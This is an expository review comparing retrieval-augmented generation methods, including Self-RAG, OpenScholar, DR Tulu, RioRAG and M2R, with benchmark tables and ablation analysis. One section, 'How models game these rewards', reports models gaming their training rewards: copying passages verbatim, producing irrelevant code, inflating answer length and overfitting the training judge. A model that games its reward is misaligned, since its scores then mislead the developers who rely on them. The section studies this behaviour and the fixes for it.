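With the default weights, B scores higher because its passage supports its sentence better. Halving the weight on support reverses the choice. The candidates tie when that weight is about 0.83, so a fairly small adjustment can change which sentence the reader sees. A developer can change the weights without retraining the model, and can also add a rule that discards any sentence the model marks as unsupported.

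The critique scores will often matter more than the text probability. A 20-token sentence has a probability of only 0.12 even if each token has a probability of 0.9, so unless the software adjusts for length, the text probability is small and differs little between candidates.

Different sentences can draw on different passages, which avoids RAG-Sequence's difficulty with answers that need more than one. But each candidate sentence still comes from a single passage. If a sentence combines a birth date from one article with an award from another, neither passage can fully support it, and the scoring will favour a simpler sentence. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With two versions of the answer and ten passages, a biography needs up to 20 candidates for each sentence in the final answer.

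### What each part contributes

Self-RAG's 7B model scored 81.2 on FActScore biographies and its 13B model 80.2, each about 3 points above plain Llama 2 with retrieved passages. On ASQA, citation precision, the share of citations that help support their sentence, was 67% for the 7B model and 70% for the 13B model, compared with less than 3% for plain Llama 2. The training therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to cite its evidence much more than the accuracy of its biographies.

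Asai and colleagues removed parts of the method from a 7B model trained on 50,000 examples. They tested the variants on PopQA, PubHealth (health claims to label true or false) and 150 questions from ASQA.

| What they removed or changed | Result they report |
|---|---|
| Trained without passages or reflection tokens | Much worse on all three tests |
| Trained with the top passage every time, but without reflection tokens | Much worse on all three tests |
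| Used only the top passage when answering | Large drop on PopQA and ASQA |
| Left the support score out when choosing sentences | Worse on ASQA |

The second row is the most direct evidence that the reflection tokens help, since that variant also trained with passages. But it always trained with one passage, however irrelevant, while Self-RAG trained with passages the critic had selected. Some of the gap may therefore come from better training passages rather than from learning to judge. The last row suggests that the support judgements are informative, because ignoring them made the chosen sentences worse.

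None of these tests used biographies. ASQA counts as long-form question answering, but Asai and colleagues capped its answers at 100 tokens, and the models they compared with Self-RAG wrote only 30 to 60 tokens, which is a sentence or two. The ablations therefore don't show which part of the method accounts for the biography scores.

Asai and colleagues trained versions of the 7B model on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 examples and compared them with the full model. Performance generally rose with the amount of data, especially on PopQA and in ASQA's citation precision, and the researchers think that still more data could help. Llama 2 trained on the same prompts and answers, but without passages or tokens, didn't improve much between 50,000 and 150,000 examples. Learning to judge may take more training data than learning to answer.

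They also varied the weight on support while the model answered ASQA questions. A higher weight raised citation precision but lowered MAUVE, an automatic fluency measure that compares generated text with human writing. They attribute this trade-off to longer, more fluent answers containing more claims that the citations don't fully support. Similarly, they say the 7B model sometimes has higher precision than the 13B model because it often writes shorter answers that stay close to the passages. FActScore ignores omissions, so some of the apparent improvement in judgement could come from writing shorter answers.

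### Whether the judgements are reliable

The main objection to Self-RAG is that the critic learns from GPT-4's labels, the generator learns from the critic's labels, and the generator then grades its own output. An error at any stage can affect the final judgement. Asai and colleagues evaluated the first two stages by checking 20 of GPT-4's labels of each type by hand and testing the critic on GPT-4 labels it hadn't seen in training.

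| Judgement | GPT-4 agrees with the researchers | Critic agrees with GPT-4 | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 95% | 93.8% | 89% |
| Relevance | 95% | 80.2% | 76% |
| Support | 90% | 93.5% | 84% |
| Usefulness | 80% | 73.5% | 59% |

The last column estimates how often the critic's label would match a person's if the two kinds of error were independent. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because it ignores cases where two errors cancel out. The usefulness figure also looks worse than it is, because many of the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, such as 4 and 5. But with only 20 labels, agreement on 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

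The support judgement matters most for factual precision. If the generator agreed with human judgements of support on 84% of sentences, it would label every sentence correctly in fewer than one in five ten-sentence biographies. Choosing the best of several candidates can make the problem worse. Suppose none of ten candidate sentences has support, and the model has a 10% chance of marking each one as supported. If these errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that the model marks at least one candidate as supported, and the software will tend to pick a wrongly marked sentence.

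Errors in writing and marking are probably related, because the model uses the same weights for both tasks. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and answered "Sam Harris". It marked the passage as relevant, the answer as fully supported and its usefulness as 5. It confused the two titles both when writing the answer and when checking it.

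The model can still catch some of its own errors. In a biography of the banker Rory Tapner, it wrote that he had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010, then marked the sentence as contradicting the passage, which reported that he stepped down in 2015. Checking the sentence against the passage was easier here than writing it correctly. But the sentence stayed in the biography, because a low support score only makes a candidate less likely to be chosen, and all the candidates may be bad. Removing it would have required the hard rule.

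Asai and colleagues also had people check 50 outputs from PopQA and the biography task. The relevance and support tokens mostly matched the annotators' judgements. The annotators judged answers to PopQA's short questions plausible and supported more often than biographies. For this check on answers, Asai and colleagues left out outputs that the model had marked as irrelevant or unsupported.

One of their published examples suggests that this check was too lenient on long text. Self-RAG wrote three sentences about the film director Sergei Bodrov from one passage. It correctly gave the first sentence a support token, but continued with the same passage for the other two and produced no support token for either. Those sentences said that Bodrov was born in Moscow and was president of a guild of film producers, neither of which the passage mentioned. The annotation counts the tokens as correct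 because the passage supports the first sentence, but a reader relying on them would have no warning that the other two are unsupported.

Self-RAG stays close to its passages. Among its correct answers on TriviaQA and PopQA, only 2% didn't appear in the retrieved text, compared with 15% to 20% for the Alpaca and Llama 2 models in the same analysis. This makes its answers easier to check, but it also suggests that Self-RAG rarely answers correctly from memory when retrieval fails to find the answer.

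### Written feedback in OpenScholar

Giving part of the judging to a separate model reduces how much a model grades its own work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Corrective RAG (CRAG), which uses an evaluator to grade each retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If no document is correct, the system searches the web instead. If some are correct, it removes their irrelevant sentences before the model writes. The evaluator checks only the documents, so it can't catch a sentence that misrepresents a good document.

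Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, kept the self-criticism but replaced the fixed tokens with written comments. A token can mark a sentence as unsupported, but it can't explain that an answer has ignored half of the relevant research. OpenScholar answers questions about scientific literature from a datastore of 45 million papers, and its answers are several hundred words long, which makes it better evidence than ASQA about long text. It works as follows:

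1. The system retrieves passages, and a reranker, a model that reads each passage together with the question, picks the best ones.
2. The language model drafts an answer with citations.
3. The same model writes up to three sentences of feedback on the draft. If something is missing, it also writes a new search query.
4. The model revises the answer for each piece of feedback in turn, with any new passages in its input.
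5. The model checks that claims which need a citation have one, and adds any that are missing.

To train a smaller model, Asai and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B go through this procedure on questions it had generated from the abstracts of 10,000 papers. The 70B model then compared each final answer with its first draft and chose the draft about 20% of the time, because the revision had changed too much or added repetition. It also discarded answers that it rated below 4.5 out of 5 for organisation, or for factual precision and citation accuracy. Asai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining answers, feedback and revisions. The same model wrote, criticised and selected the training data, so any blind spot it has could pass through all three stages.

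Asai and colleagues then removed one component at a time and tested the system on 100 questions about computer science. The correctness score in the table depends mostly on whether an answer includes key points that experts listed, and partly on qualities such as length and use of citations. Citation F1 combines citation precision with citation recall (the share of sentences that their citations fully support).

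| Version | Correctness, trained 8B | Citation F1, trained 8B | Correctness, GPT-4o | Citation F1, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Without the extra training | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Without the reranker | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Without feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Without the citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Feedback clearly helped GPT-4o, which had no special training. It barely changed the correctness of the trained 8B model's answers, and their citations were slightly better without it. Asai and colleagues conclude that more powerful models benefit more from criticising themselves. But they also designed the training to help the small model write better answers without feedback, so the result could mean that the training worked. They would have needed to test the untrained 8B model with and without feedback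 to distinguish between these explanations.

Selecting good passages mattered more for citations than criticising the answer did. Removing the reranker lowered citation F1 by almost 20 points for the 8B model and by more than 16 for GPT-4o. This fits the finding from Adapt-LLM that search quality mattered more than a model's decisions about when to search.

The extra training helped more clearly when the model received many passages. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B got worse beyond ten passages, and its citation F1 fell as low as 10. The trained model performed well with up to 20 passages, with a citation F1 of around 40. A model must be able to use many passages to write a long answer that draws on many papers, whether or not it critiques its draft.

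These scores don't measure factual precision, because an answer can include the expected points and cite its sources well while also making false claims that the rubric doesn't cover. Experts preferred the 8B system's answers to those written by other experts in 51% of comparisons, and the GPT-4o version's in 70%, mainly because they covered more. But the experts didn't compare answers with and without feedback, so their preferences don't measure the value of the critique. The full procedure with GPT-4o cost about five cents a question, compared with one cent for just giving GPT-4o the passages.

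*Nature* has since accepted the paper, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement from Ai2, one of the institutes that developed OpenScholar.

### Recent tests of Self-RAG

Researchers still use Self-RAG as a baseline, though mostly on short answers. *Token-Guard* (2026), which proposes a rival way to control errors while a model writes, compared Self-RAG with two methods that rely on self-criticism. In Self-Refine, a model comments on its answer and revises it, while in Self-Reflection, it regenerates the answer over several rounds. The scores below measure overlap with a reference answer, averaged over seven test sets.

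| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 |
| Self-Reflection | 30.9 |
| Self-Refine | 38.0 |
| Self-RAG | 51.8 |

Much of Self-RAG's lead probably comes from its retriever. A model that rereads its own answer without new evidence can notice a contradiction or a gap, but it can't check a date it never learned. Self-RAG beat the base model by 45 points on HaluEval, a set of tests for made-up content, but by only about 6 on each of two subsets of DROP, which requires reasoning over a paragraph. Critique tokens can reject a bad passage but can't supply a good one, and *Token-Guard* also reports that Self-RAG's performance drops sharply when retrieval becomes unreliable.

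*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) compared Self-RAG with a new system that needs no fine-tuning, testing both on rare facts such as where a little-known person studied. The new system searches for several wordings of the same relation, so a search for where someone was "educated" also finds "alma mater". On the MALT benchmark, with ten passages, Self-RAG gave exactly the right answer 54.2% of the time. In the new system, the untuned Llama 2 7B chat model scored 58.6%, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.3%.

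These results don't show that better searching makes reflection tokens unnecessary, because the systems also differed in other ways. In the new system, GPT-4o mini, a stronger commercial model, first summarises the retrieved passages, focusing on the relation the question asks about, and the Llama model answers from the summary. The five models that Alam and colleagues tested this way all scored between 58.6% and 61.0%, even though their scores without any passages ranged from 13.6% to 34.7%, so their accuracy with passages probably depended mostly on the summaries. Self-RAG had to work from the passages directly, and the version tested was built on Llama 2 in 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how much the same training would add to a newer base model.

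## Reinforcement learning for searching and writing long answers

Self-RAG's generator never got feedback on its own answers. Reinforcement learning provides this feedback by scoring whole answers that the model researches and writes itself. Wang, Ren and colleagues argue in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that imitating templates or a stronger model's answers limits how well a model adapts to new kinds of question. A model that learns from its own attempts can find ways of using evidence that weren't in any example.

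Early systems relied on people for the scores. WebGPT (2021) learned to use a web browser by copying people and was then trained on human feedback. GopherCite (2022) used human preferences to train a model to support its answers with quotations. Search-R1 (2025) was trained mainly on questions with short known answers, which software can check. *APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists Search-R1's average accuracy on four sets of multi-fact questions as 32.4%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary retrieval with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

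### How a model learns from a group of answers

Most recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same question. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which contains the model's reasoning, its search queries, the passages they returned and the final answer.
2. A scorer gives each final answer a reward r.
3. The software compares each reward with the others in the group to get an advantage A, which says how much better or worse than average the attempt was.
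4. Training makes the tokens in above-average trajectories more probable and those in below-average ones less probable.

As in Self-RAG, training masks out the retrieved passages, so the model gets no credit or blame for text that the search engine supplied.

The advantage is

A = (r − μ) / (σ + a tiny constant)

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. PPO, the method that Asai and colleagues avoided because of its cost, typically trains a second network to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

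Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about how Mary I came to the throne, and a judge gives them these made-up scores:

| Answer | Judge's score | Advantage | Exact-match reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |

The judge's scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.218. Training therefore pushes the model strongly away from D and towards A, but has little effect on B and C.

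The last two columns show why a reward like Search-R1's fails for long answers. Mary's accession can be explained in many different words, and none of the four answers exactly matches a reference answer. All four get the same reward, 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. The model also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026), a system for short questions, drops any question that the model has answered correctly in all five attempts.

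Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the judge's scores were 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the first and last answers would get advantages of about +1.41 and −1.41, as if they differed greatly in quality. The difference could easily be noise. Wang and colleagues found that language model judges gave the same long answer different scores on different runs.

To keep a single group from changing the model too much, GRPO limits each update. For every token the model wrote, training maximises

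min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and clip keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.10 gains nothing from rising above 0.12. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage, so training makes a good search less likely when a bad answer follows it. Chen and colleagues therefore reward the model separately for its plan and use imitation to teach the model to carry out that plan. Their system averaged 37.6% on the four question sets, 5.2 points above Search-R1, though the two systems were trained on different data.

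Training a model to search for short answers doesn't guarantee that it will write good long ones. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested Search-R1 on four long-form benchmarks, where it averaged 14.9. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, averaged about 36.6 with search results pasted into its prompt. Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model also trained mainly on short answers, averaged 50.0, so some of Search-R1's weakness may come from its older, smaller base model.

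### Rubrics that change during training

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu from Qwen3-8B in two stages. In the supervised stage, it imitated about 16,000 trajectories, mostly written by GPT-5, for long and short questions. In the reinforcement learning stage, it made eight attempts at each of about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. It could search the web, open pages and search scientific papers.

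The reward comes mainly from a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question. A judge model gives the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the score is

score = Σ (weight × judgement) / Σ positive weights

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. If an answer gets 1, 1 and 0.5 on three positive criteria with weights of 1, and 1 on a fault with a weight of −1, it scores (2.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5.

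A language model writes the first criteria after reading search results for the question. During training, it also reads the eight attempts, including their search results, and adds criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones. For example, if one attempt finds an important fact, the model can add a criterion that requires it. The system keeps at most five added criteria per question, choosing those on which the scores vary most. It drops any criterion on which all the attempts score the same, because such a criterion has no effect on the advantages.

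Smaller rewards encourage correct formatting, searching and citations. For the citation reward, a judge checks whether the cited passages support each claim and whether claims without a citation need one. No other part of the reward checks an answer claim by claim, and this one doesn't check whether the claims are true.

The table shows what each stage added. SQAv2 requires summaries of scientific literature, HealthBench covers medicine, ResearchQA covers many academic fields, and DeepResearchBench covers general topics.

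| Version | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search results pasted in | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After supervised training | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

The paper reports an average of 53.9 after supervised training, but the four scores average 54.5. Using 54.5, supervised training added 22.6 points and reinforcement learning added another 11.1. Reinforcement learning also took far more compute, about 27,000 GPU hours over 70 days, compared with 136 GPU hours for supervised training. The untrained model scored lower with search tools than with pasted results on three of the four benchmarks, so it needed training to use the tools well.

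Reinforcement learning helped most on SQAv2, where the score rose by 16.0 points. That equals the average of the gains on the benchmark's four parts:

| Part of the SQAv2 score | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Citation precision | 25.2 |
| Citation recall | 20.0 |
| Rubric coverage | 11.0 |
| Answer precision | 7.8 |

Citations therefore account for about 70% of the improvement. "Answer precision" seems to measure relevance, not the share of claims that are true, and none of the four benchmarks reports factual precision. As with OpenScholar, high scores for coverage and citations don't rule out false claims. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, supervised training raised accuracy from 70.5% to 75.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 75.9%.

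DR Tulu's average score was slightly higher than the 64.9 of OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial system from 2025, and DR Tulu cost about a thousandth as much per question. But it was ahead only on SQAv2 and trailed by 1.0 to 3.5 points on the other three benchmarks. Two of OpenAI's scores come from samples of only 100 questions.

In the ablations, reinforcement learning greatly improved Qwen3-8B even without supervised training, but it worked better when the model had first imitated just 5% of the examples. Shao and colleagues also tried an extra round of supervised training on the model's own best trajectories. This improved the supervised model but led to worse results after reinforcement learning.

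They then compared rubrics that stayed fixed, training an intermediate version of the model for 500 steps on scientific questions.

| Rubric | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Question-specific, written without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
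| Question-specific, written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

All three rubrics raised the SQAv2 score, but the first two lowered the other scores and the search-based rubric barely kept them level. The search-based rubrics may have done better partly because they were more specific. Over half of their criteria stated a particular fact the answer should contain, compared with 22% of those written without search. Letting the rubric change during training added as much as 2 points on average, and this gain grew as training went on.

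The gains don't depend on a judge stronger than the model being trained. After 1,000 steps, training with Qwen3-8B as both judge and rubric writer reached an average of 58.3, compared with 59.6 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The reinforcement learning stage is therefore unlikely to be just passing on a better model's knowledge, although the supervised stage does some of that.

### Counting the facts an answer covers

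RioRAG, the system that Wang and colleagues propose, receives passages and doesn't search for itself, so training affects only how it reads and writes. They took 10,000 questions from ELI5, discarded the human answers and fetched web pages for each question. The reward comes from those pages:

1. A language model reads each page separately and extracts "nuggets", short factual statements that are relevant to the question.
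2. It merges the nuggets into one checklist and removes duplicates.
3. The score s is the share of the checklist that the answer covers.

Checking against a short list is easier than asking a judge to read all the pages at once and give the answer an overall mark. But a longer answer tends to cover more of the list, so RioRAG reduces the reward once the answer's length l exceeds a limit l₀:

r = s × exp[−k((l − l₀) / τ)ᵐ]

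The settings τ, k and m control how quickly the reward falls. Suppose l₀ and τ are both 400 tokens, k is 1 and m is 2. A 400-token answer that covers seven of ten items gets a reward of 0.70. A 600-token answer that covers eight gets 0.8 × exp(−0.25) = 0.62, so the longer answer scores lower even though it covers one more item.

Wang and colleagues tested RioRAG on LongFact, a set of questions that call for many facts, and on RAGChecker, which draws on ten existing datasets. They compared it with their own versions of two supervised methods, GopherCite and Chain-of-Note. In Chain-of-Note, the model takes notes on the retrieved passages. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Fact recall measures how many facts from a reference answer appear in the model's answer. The hallucination metric counts false claims that no retrieved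 page supports.

| Method | LongFact fact recall | RAGChecker fact recall | RAGChecker hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the prompt, no training | 49.6 | 38.3 | 37.0 |
| Chain-of-Note, supervised | 62.2 | 54.2 | 22.6 |
| GopherCite, supervised | 63.2 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| DPO | 62.8 | 61.2 | 27.8 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 | 66.3 | 20.9 |

RioRAG has no supervised stage, so the supervised methods are the best available comparison. Its fact recall was higher than that of the better supervised method by 9.6 points on LongFact and 3.7 points on RAGChecker. Its hallucination score was only 1.7 points better than Chain-of-Note's. The hallucination figure for GopherCite is doubtful, because its supervised and untrained versions have identical values on five of the eight RAGChecker measures. The paper doesn't specify which base model produced these results, though its experiments on model size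 used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Earlier supervised training still matters when reinforcement learning starts without a supervised stage. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues report gains of 24.4% for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 29.6% for a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The plain pretrained model struggled to find good answers to learn from.

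The design of the reward had a large effect on the results.

| Version | LongFact fact recall |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8 |
| Without the length penalty | 56.2 |
| Score from a 32-billion-parameter judge instead of the checklist | 54.7 |
| Attempts collected in advance, not during training | 49.3 |
| Direct quality rating instead of informativeness | 39.5 |
| Checklist written from whole pages, without extracting nuggets first | 37.0 |

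The last two versions scored well below the untrained model's 49.6. If all of them started from the same model, reinforcement learning with a poor reward was worse than no training.

RioRAG's evaluation comes closer to measuring factual precision than DR Tulu's, because its hallucination metric counts false claims. But the metric leaves out false claims that the model repeats from a retrieved page, and Wang and colleagues don't report the overall share of claims that are true. The reward doesn't penalize false claims, so two answers of the same length that cover the same items get the same reward, even if one also contains several errors.

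### Keeping facts near the answer

An agent may run many searches before it starts writing, so the passage that supports a sentence can be thousands of tokens away. *Micro-Macro Retrieval* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models use evidence more reliably when it is close to the text they are writing. In its system, M2R, the model searches Wikipedia while reasoning and saves important findings under short labels. While answering, it looks up each saved fact by its label just before using it. Self-RAG also retrieves while it writes, but only from outside documents.

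The evidence that nearness matters is mixed. Feng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 read 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy fell sharply when that document was in the middle. If only nearness mattered, the first document should have been the hardest to use, because it was farthest from the answer. Feng and colleagues also argue that the way models encode position makes tokens contribute less the farther away they are, but that doesn't explain why the middle did worst. The experiment does support putting evidence next to the answer, because that keeps it out of the middle.

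Feng and colleagues trained M2R from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, without a supervised stage. The reward compares words with a known short answer:

r = F1(final answer) + ⅓ × F1(saved facts) + ⅒ × F1(agreement between the two)

An answer with no correct words gets 0.1 if its format is right and 0 otherwise.

Feng and colleagues first trained their model to search and save facts, and only then to look them up while answering. It answered 38.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 21.0% for ordinary retrieval. When they trained both phases together, it answered only 13.2% correctly. The first round of reinforcement learning, on searching and saving, served part of the purpose that imitation served for DR Tulu.

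The table gives exact-match accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model. ReSearch is an earlier system that also uses reinforcement learning but searches only while reasoning.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 31.9 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 42.4 |
| M2R | 44.1 | 48.9 | 24.1 | 44.6 |

ReSearch had already achieved most of the improvement over ordinary retrieval, and M2R added about 1.5 points on average. In another test, the model still saved its facts but received them all at once before it began to answer. It scored 23.4% on MuSiQue, compared with 24.1% when it looked them up one at a time. This is the paper's most direct test of nearness, but the 0.7-point difference on about 2,400 questions could be due to chance.

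M2R's answers are short, although the paper's subtitle refers to long-form hallucination. To make the task longer, Feng and colleagues joined several questions into one prompt. M2R's average lead over ReSearch was 2.5 points with three questions and 2.0 with five, but its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 14.3%, even though it could look up saved facts. These tests require separate short answers rather than connected prose, and they don't measure factual precision.

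M2R took less than 10% longer than ReSearch on average, and its saved facts usually took up fewer than 150 tokens. If a test on full-length answers showed a clear benefit, developers could add the method with little overhead.

### How models game these rewards

A model can raise its reward without writing better answers. DR Tulu's citation reward encourages the model to copy passages word for word, because a copied sentence is always supported by its source. Shao and colleagues relied on updates to the rubric to identify such behaviour and penalise it with a negatively weighted criterion.

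To demonstrate this in a small experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, for a survey of research on retrieval-augmented generation. The rubric started with a single criterion, that the answer should mention the first paper on the subject. Some attempts contained Python code instead of a survey. A fixed rubric did nothing to discourage this, but the changing rubric began to penalise irrelevant code, which then became less common. The experiment covers only one request and a deliberately weak rubric, but it shows how a changing rubric can come to penalise a fault that nobody expected.

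Turning off a reward can also cause problems. Shao and colleagues stopped the citation reward after 650 steps because the reward had levelled off and checking citations slowed training. Citation quality later dropped, so they turned the reward back on for the last 650 of the 4,000 steps. The rubric alone evidently didn't maintain citation quality over a long run.

RioRAG's answers grew longer when Wang and colleagues removed the length penalty. They call this reward hacking, although the reward hardly changed. With the penalty, answers first grew longer and then shorter, without losing reward. M2R rewards agreement between the facts a model saves and its final answer, which could encourage the model to save whatever it plans to say, right or wrong. The scoring rule prevents this from earning much reward, because a completely wrong answer gets at most 0.1 however consistent it is.

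Even with these fixes, training still optimises the scores of a single judge. Shao and colleagues found that the DR Tulu versions with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks. They suspect that the model partly learned to produce what the training judge scored highly, which differed from what the benchmark judges scored highly.

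## Whether training adds to retrieval at answer time

A long training run like DR Tulu's is worthwhile only if it improves how the model uses retrieved passages.

### The case for leaving the model alone

Pretraining and instruction tuning have already taught capable models to answer questions about text in their input, including retrieved passages. Developers who don't train a model further to use retrieval can switch to a better retriever or a newer datastore without worrying that the model has adapted to the old one. They also don't have to repeat the training for every new base model.

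Even older language models benefited from retrieved passages without being trained to use them. Muhlgay and colleagues gave GPT-Neo and OPT models Wikipedia text found by BM25 and refreshed it every eight tokens. Models of every size picked the true sentence more often with this text than without it, although the test measured the probability the models gave to existing sentences, not the accuracy of what they would write.

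Replacing the retriever can help a lot, even with no change to the language model. *RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 65B, an open model with no special training on passages, with three retrievers. The model averaged 45.0 over ten tests without passages, 47.5 with the weakest retriever and 53.4 with the strongest, DRAGON+. The benefit was much smaller on ELI5, the only one of the ten tests that calls for answers of a paragraph or more. DRAGON+ raised that score from 23.4 to 23.8, and the other two retrievers lowered it.

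A stronger model may also need less elaborate retrieval software. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) compared a simple method, which retrieves passages and puts them back in their original order, with two systems that first have a language model summarise the document. With the simple method and 30,000 tokens of retrieved text, GPT-4o correctly answered 93.1% of multiple-choice questions about very long documents, 2 to 8 points more than with the other two systems. When documents were short enough to fit in the prompt, giving GPT-4o the whole text worked better than any kind of retrieval.

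These results support simple retrieval, but Laitenberger and colleagues didn't compare trained models with untrained ones. They also tested only multiple-choice and short-answer questions about one document at a time, while writing a biography may require combining information from several documents.

### Where Self-RAG's improvement comes from

Asai and colleagues included a control that can be used to separate the sources of Self-RAG's improvement. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same prompts and answers as Self-RAG, but without passages or reflection tokens, and gave it passages only at answer time. In the table, correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

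| 7B model | FActScore, biographies | Correctness, ASQA | Citation precision, ASQA | Citation recall, ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | 44.5 | 7.9 | – | – |
| Llama 2 with passages | 78.0 | 15.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuned control with passages | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Self-RAG | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |

On biographies, passages added 33.5 points, ordinary fine-tuning added 0.2, and Self-RAG's training and method of choosing sentences added another 3.0. Passages therefore account for about 91% of the total gain. The last 3 points look more valuable as a reduction in errors, since unsupported claims fell from 21.8% in the control's biographies to 18.8% in Self-RAG's, a drop of about one in seven.

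On ASQA, ordinary fine-tuning doubled correctness, but Self-RAG scored a point lower than this fine-tuned control. Its answers had about the same coverage as the control's, so its big advantage, better citations, benefits only readers who check sources.

The citation scores also favour Self-RAG because it writes each sentence from a single passage, which can serve as the citation. The control had to select which of several passages to cite, and its training examples contained no passages. When Asai and colleagues gave ChatGPT passages in its prompt, its citation precision was 65.1% and its recall was 76.6%. So in 2023 a capable model could already cite about as well as Self-RAG without Self-RAG's training.

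### Other explanations for the 3 points

Self-RAG chooses each sentence of a biography from up to 20 candidates, while the control writes its answer once. Choosing the best of many candidates can raise precision without a change in training. In a fairer test, the control would have written as many candidates, and a separate fact-checker would have chosen among them.

Length could also explain the gap, because Self-RAG's 7B version tends to write short answers. Suppose the control writes a biography with 30 claims, of which 78.2% have support. If it left out one unsupported claim, its precision would rise to 80.9%, almost the same as Self-RAG's. Leaving out a doubtful claim is often right, but a model can learn to do that without learning to use passages better.

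The base models were weak as well. Llama 2 7B hadn't learned to follow instructions before this training, which is probably why ordinary fine-tuning helped so much on ASQA. General chat training closed almost the whole gap with Self-RAG on biographies. Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 79.9 when given passages, compared with 80.2 for Self-RAG at the same size.

Training appears to help more on short answers. Self-RAG 7B beat the fine-tuned control by 6.2 points on PopQA, 9.1 on TriviaQA and 8.1 on PubHealth. These tests use different measures from FActScore, but they suggest that results on short answers can overstate how much grounded training adds to long ones.

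### InstructRetro's matched control

A much larger experiment avoids several of these problems. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *InstructRetro*, started with a GPT model that had 43 billion parameters and had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They then made two versions:

1. One trained on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval, using RETRO's encoder and cross-attention. For each 64-token chunk, it received two neighbours from a datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens. The extra parts brought it to 48 billion parameters.
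2. The control trained on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval.

Both versions then went through the same instruction tuning, on 128,000 examples, and both answered with the five best-matching passages in their prompts. The comparison therefore tests what retrieval during training adds when a model also gets passages at answer time.

Wang and colleagues used four sets of questions that need answers a few sentences long. One is doc2dial, a public set of conversations based on documents. The other three are private, two about car manuals and one about IT documentation. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

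| Model, with passages in the prompt | doc2dial | Car manual 1 | Car manual 2 | IT documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 32.3 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| Control, 43B | 32.9 | 58.2 | 50.9 | 31.4 |
| InstructRetro with its encoder, 48B | 36.0 | 63.2 | 56.8 | 34.1 |
| InstructRetro without its encoder, 43B | 35.7 | 63.5 | 57.5 | 34.1 |

Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 10% over the control, or 4.4 points. The gain appeared on all four sets and required only 2.58% more GPU time over the whole of pretraining.

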